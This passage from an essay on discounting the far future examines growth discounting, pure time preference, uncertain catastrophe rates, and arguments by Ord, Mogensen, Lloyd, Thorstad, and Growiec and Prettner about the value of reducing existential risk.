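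Growth at this rate would make people about 150 times as rich. On the utility scale from Jones's log model, the value of a year of life would rise from 6 to 11, so each life-year lost would be nearly twice as valuable as one today. If η were 2, the mistake would be even larger, because the growth term would shrink the loss about 22,000-fold while the true value of each life-year would rise by about a sixth.

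Growth counts in the calculation only because it improves people's lives. If the growth depends on a dangerous technology, that improvement is also a reason to accept some risk. The amount of risk worth accepting depends on how much better people's lives would become, and a 150-fold increase in consumption may make them far less than 150 times better.

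## The discounting that remains: extinction risk and time preference

Removing the growth term leaves δ, the sum of pure time preference, ρ, and the catastrophe rate, h. A critic could still use either one to argue that the far future counts for little, since even a small rate is enough over long periods. At 0.5% a year, ten billion lives 5,000 years from now count for about a seventh of one life today.

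### Pure time preference

Ord normally sets ρ to zero. He writes that philosophers almost uniformly do the same because they see a bias towards the present as unfair, while economists more often use a positive rate such as 1%. In Ord's example, some damage begins in 500 years and continues for a billion years. At 1% a year, the whole stream is equivalent to about 100 years of damage when it begins. Discounting over the 500 years before then multiplies that by exp(−5), or 0.0067, which leaves about two-thirds of a year. A billion years of damage would then count as less bad than one year of the same damage now.

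The usual argument for setting ρ to zero is that a person's date of birth doesn't make them less deserving or their needs less pressing. Andreas Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, replies that we can be justified in caring more about some people without thinking that others matter less. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think she has a higher moral status. The next generation are our children, and later generations are more and more distantly related to us, so perhaps we may likewise give their wellbeing less and less weight. The title comes from Stern, who rejects pure time preference but thought this argument for it had "some traction".

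Parfit argued that kinship could not justify an ordinary discount rate. He thought special ties make no difference to how wrong it is to inflict grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, since most people would have much stronger reasons not to turn a runaway trolley onto their own child than onto a stranger.

Parfit's other objection is stronger. Kinship adds extra concern for relatives to the concern we owe everyone. That extra concern can shrink to nothing, but a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger living today. A constant discount rate eventually breaks this rule. Mogensen calculates that 1.5% a year, the rate of pure time preference that Nordhaus used, gives people in 500 years a weight of 1/1,710. Only someone who also preferred a benefit for one of us to the same benefit for 1,710 living strangers could accept that weight. Mogensen thinks this preference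 is too partial to one's own group.

Mogensen argues that this limit applies even to humanity as a whole, although no living person is a stranger to the whole human race. He reasons that we could have discovered human beings on another planet, and that not having done so is no reason to treat our descendants worse. He concludes that, leaving aside the risk of extinction, the weight should plausibly never fall below 1/500, which means large future populations could still dominate our decisions.

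*Time discounting, consistency, and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) defends a more radical view called Robust Temporalism, which holds that closeness in time in itself always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. Lloyd imagines someone trapped in a bunker with two missiles who has time to disarm only one. One missile will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Many of the people he asked would save the 5,000.

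Survey evidence on such intuitions is mixed. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick that Lloyd discusses, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. But when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to be as good as saving 100 lives now, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. Frederick suspected that respondents might have taken the question as a hint that future lives should count for less.

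Lloyd explains why time matters by appealing to the events that people can still influence. The person in the bunker and the residents of the first town can affect almost everything that happens after the next five days. The residents of the second town, seventy years from now, can no longer affect the years in between. Lloyd suggests that sharing responsibility for the same stretch of history creates a special obligation, as friendship does. Beard and Kaczmarek also appeal to overlapping moral concern to argue that we should care less about wellbeing the later it comes.

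This explanation is not very convincing. Friends share a history, whereas two strangers who could both influence the 2040s may have nothing else in common. Lloyd admits he does not yet know how to define the degree of overlap. The explanation also does not apply to beings who cannot have moral duties. If babies are among them, the person in the bunker would have an extra reason to save the adults of the first town but not its babies.

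Even Lloyd rejects a constant discount rate. Any constant positive rate implies that, after some date, saving a billion people counts for less than saving one person today, which he calls extremely implausible. He instead wants the weight of future lives to level off above zero, because a general duty to save people remains after any special obligation has faded.

A weight that falls quickly and then levels off can reverse preferences over time. A government today might choose to help a slightly larger group in 2200 rather than a group in 2150, because both are remote, while a government in 2140 would choose the group in 2150. Mogensen does not think this is irrational, because the two governments would represent different people with different ties.

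A floor on the weight keeps the value of the far future from shrinking to nothing, but the level of the floor still affects particular decisions. In the calculation by Greaves and colleagues, an asteroid system saves lives at $400 each. With a floor of 1/500, that becomes up to $200,000 per life after weighting. Lloyd compares malaria nets, which save a life for about $3,500, with preventing extinction from biotechnology, for which the lowest estimate he cites is $0.10 per life-year, or $7 for a life of 70 years. So $3,500 would either save one person soon or add 500 lives, mostly in the distant future. The nets are the better use of the money if the floor is clearly below 1/500, which Lloyd finds reasonably plausible.

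This figure happens to equal Mogensen's floor. But the cost estimate is much less certain than the comparison makes it seem. Its upper end is $100 per life-year, or $7,000 per life, and at that price the nets do more good per dollar even without discounting.

### An uncertain catastrophe rate

Unlike ρ, the catastrophe rate is a part of δ that Ord accepts, but nobody knows its value. In Appendix A, Ord claims that when we are uncertain about this rate, we should discount the far future at the rate of the safest world we find plausible.

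Suppose there is an even chance that h is 1% a year or 0.01% a year, and that it will stay the same forever. It is tempting to use the average, which is about 0.5%. But the chance of surviving 1,000 years is

½ × exp(−10) + ½ × exp(−0.1) ≈ 45%.

A constant rate of 0.5% would give less than 1%. The constant rate that matches 45% is about 0.08%, and the matching rate is even lower for longer periods.

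| Years from now | Chance of survival | Constant rate that gives the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68% | 0.39% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 0.08% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 0.017% |

This happens because people still alive in 1,000 years would almost certainly be in the safe world, so its rate is the one that matters from then on. Being less confident that we are in the safe world reduces the value of the future, but only by a fixed factor. Lowering the probability of the safe world from 50% to 1% reduces the chance of surviving 10,000 years from 18% to about 0.4%.

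The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about uncertain discount rates, which led to a long dispute. Weitzman averaged the *present* value of a future benefit across the possible rates. In 2004 Christian Gollier pointed out that averaging the *future* value of money invested today gives the opposite result, with the effective rate rising towards the highest possible rate. With the same two rates, £1 grows over 1,000 years to about £22,000 at the higher rate or £1.11 at the lower. The average is about £11,000, equivalent to a rate of 0.93%.

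Greaves reports a widespread consensus that something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct, although economists still disagree about why and under what conditions. Ord's version is easier to defend because it concerns the chance of survival rather than the return on an investment. If two worlds are equally likely, the overall chance of survival is the average of the chances in each.

### If the danger never ends

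A critic can still deny that a very safe world is plausible. One essay on an online forum argues that existing threats will linger, people will keep inventing new ones, and dangerous technology will keep getting cheaper. Its author cites Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe over the next century but uses a lower figure of about one in ten. The author also argues that the present is at most about ten times as dangerous as the long run, which puts the lasting risk at about 1 in 10,000 a year. After allowing for greater danger over the next two centuries, the author expects humanity to survive about 8,200 more years, with about a trillion people still to be born.

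This is far below the usual estimates but still well over a hundred future people for each person alive today. It also depends on near certainty that humanity will never become much safer. One reader replied that humanity has a better than even chance of reaching a secure state, with better defences against disease, settlements in space, and AI systems that enforce treaties. The reader put the risk in that state at around one in a million per century. An even chance of reaching it would give an expected future of about 50 million years. Even a 1% chance would give a million years, about 120 times the essay's figure.

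The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related objection in *High risk, low reward*. He argues that the more dangerous we think the future is, the harder it becomes to show that reducing the danger has astronomical value. The main point is easy to derive. Let each year of human life be worth v, and let the catastrophe rate be h every year. The chance of surviving t years is (1 − h)^t, so the future is worth

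v(1 − h) + v(1 − h)² + … = v(1 − h)/h,

or about v/h when h is small. Now remove this year's risk and leave the risk in every later year unchanged. Everything in the sum becomes 1/(1 − h) times as likely, so the total rises to v/h. The gain is

v/h − v(1 − h)/h = v.

Removing a whole year's risk is therefore worth one year of human life, however high the risk is. If the annual risk is 1 in 10,000, the future is worth about 10,000 years, and removing this year's risk has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving it. A higher risk raises that chance but shortens the expected future in proportion.

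Thorstad uses centuries instead of years. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, and cutting every century's risk by a tenth is worth only five-ninths of a century. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed, the cut to this century's risk is worth only 4.5 times the present century.

These gains are small only compared with the enormous figures common in arguments about the far future. With eight billion people alive, v is eight billion life-years. If a $1 billion programme reduced this year's risk by a thousandth of its current level, it would save eight million life-years at $125 each. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable, but he disputes the claim that it is astronomically more important than problems such as poverty.

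The result changes greatly if the risk later falls. The table shows Thorstad's figures for the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20% per century during a dangerous period and much lower afterwards.

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
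| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

The dangerous period has to be short because we are unlikely to survive a long one whatever we do now. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who faces that risk every day for a year. The first should work hard to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

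Thorstad doubts that the danger will end so soon. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century. A colony on Mars would offer much less protection from a hostile AI or an engineered disease. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, richer societies spend so much more on safety that the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in this model comes from consumption, while most of the feared risks come from new technology. Countries also have an incentive to leave safety spending to others. Thorstad does not assess the argument that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period.

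These are good reasons to doubt that safety is coming, but we don't need to be confident of it for reducing risk now to be valuable. If there is a 10% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01% per century, the cut in Thorstad's table is worth at least 16 centuries on average. This reasoning, which is the same as Ord's about uncertain rates, becomes less persuasive as the chance of safety gets smaller, because the conclusion then depends on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous value.

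### Extinction risk and impatience

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that the catastrophe rate also creates a practical problem, because a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it. In their model, people discount the future only because they might die, either individually or in a catastrophe that kills everyone. A selfish person treats the two risks alike. But a family that cares equally about all its generations can make up for individual deaths by having children. If births replace deaths, only the extinction risk h is left, and it becomes the family's discount rate. People who come to believe that h is higher therefore become more impatient.

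This is a mathematical result, and they do not test it on how people behave. The result holds for investments that leave the extinction risk, h, unchanged. If h rises from 0.1% to 1% a year, the chance that anyone will be around to benefit from a sea wall in 100 years falls from 90% to 37%. The sea wall becomes a worse investment, and so does any safety project that would take decades to start working.

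Spending that reduces the risk soon is different. With some pure time preference as well, the future is worth about v/(ρ + h). Removing this year's risk avoids a chance h of losing it, so the gain is about

v · h/(ρ + h).

If ρ is zero, this gain is v, as in Thorstad's model, whatever the level of risk. If ρ is positive, the gain rises with the risk. Growiec and Prettner note that macroeconomic models typically use a discount rate of about 5%. With ρ at 5%, raising h from 0.1% to 1% increases the value of removing this year's risk from about 2% of v to 17%. An impatient society therefore has a much stronger reason to act quickly when it learns that it is in greater danger.

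Growiec and Prettner acknowledge an exception when people believe that a particular intervention would lower the risk. But lowering the risk is the whole purpose of spending money on preventing extinction, so the exception covers most of the cases that matter. Their argument works better as an explanation of why people who think catastrophe is unavoidable might stop planning for the future.

Ord points out in Appendix A that lowering the risk of catastrophe also lowers the discount rate. If ρ is zero and a policy permanently cuts h from 0.1% to 0.05% a year, the expected future doubles from about 1,000 years to 2,000. An economist who evaluates that policy at a fixed rate of 0.1% is assuming that it does not reduce the risk.
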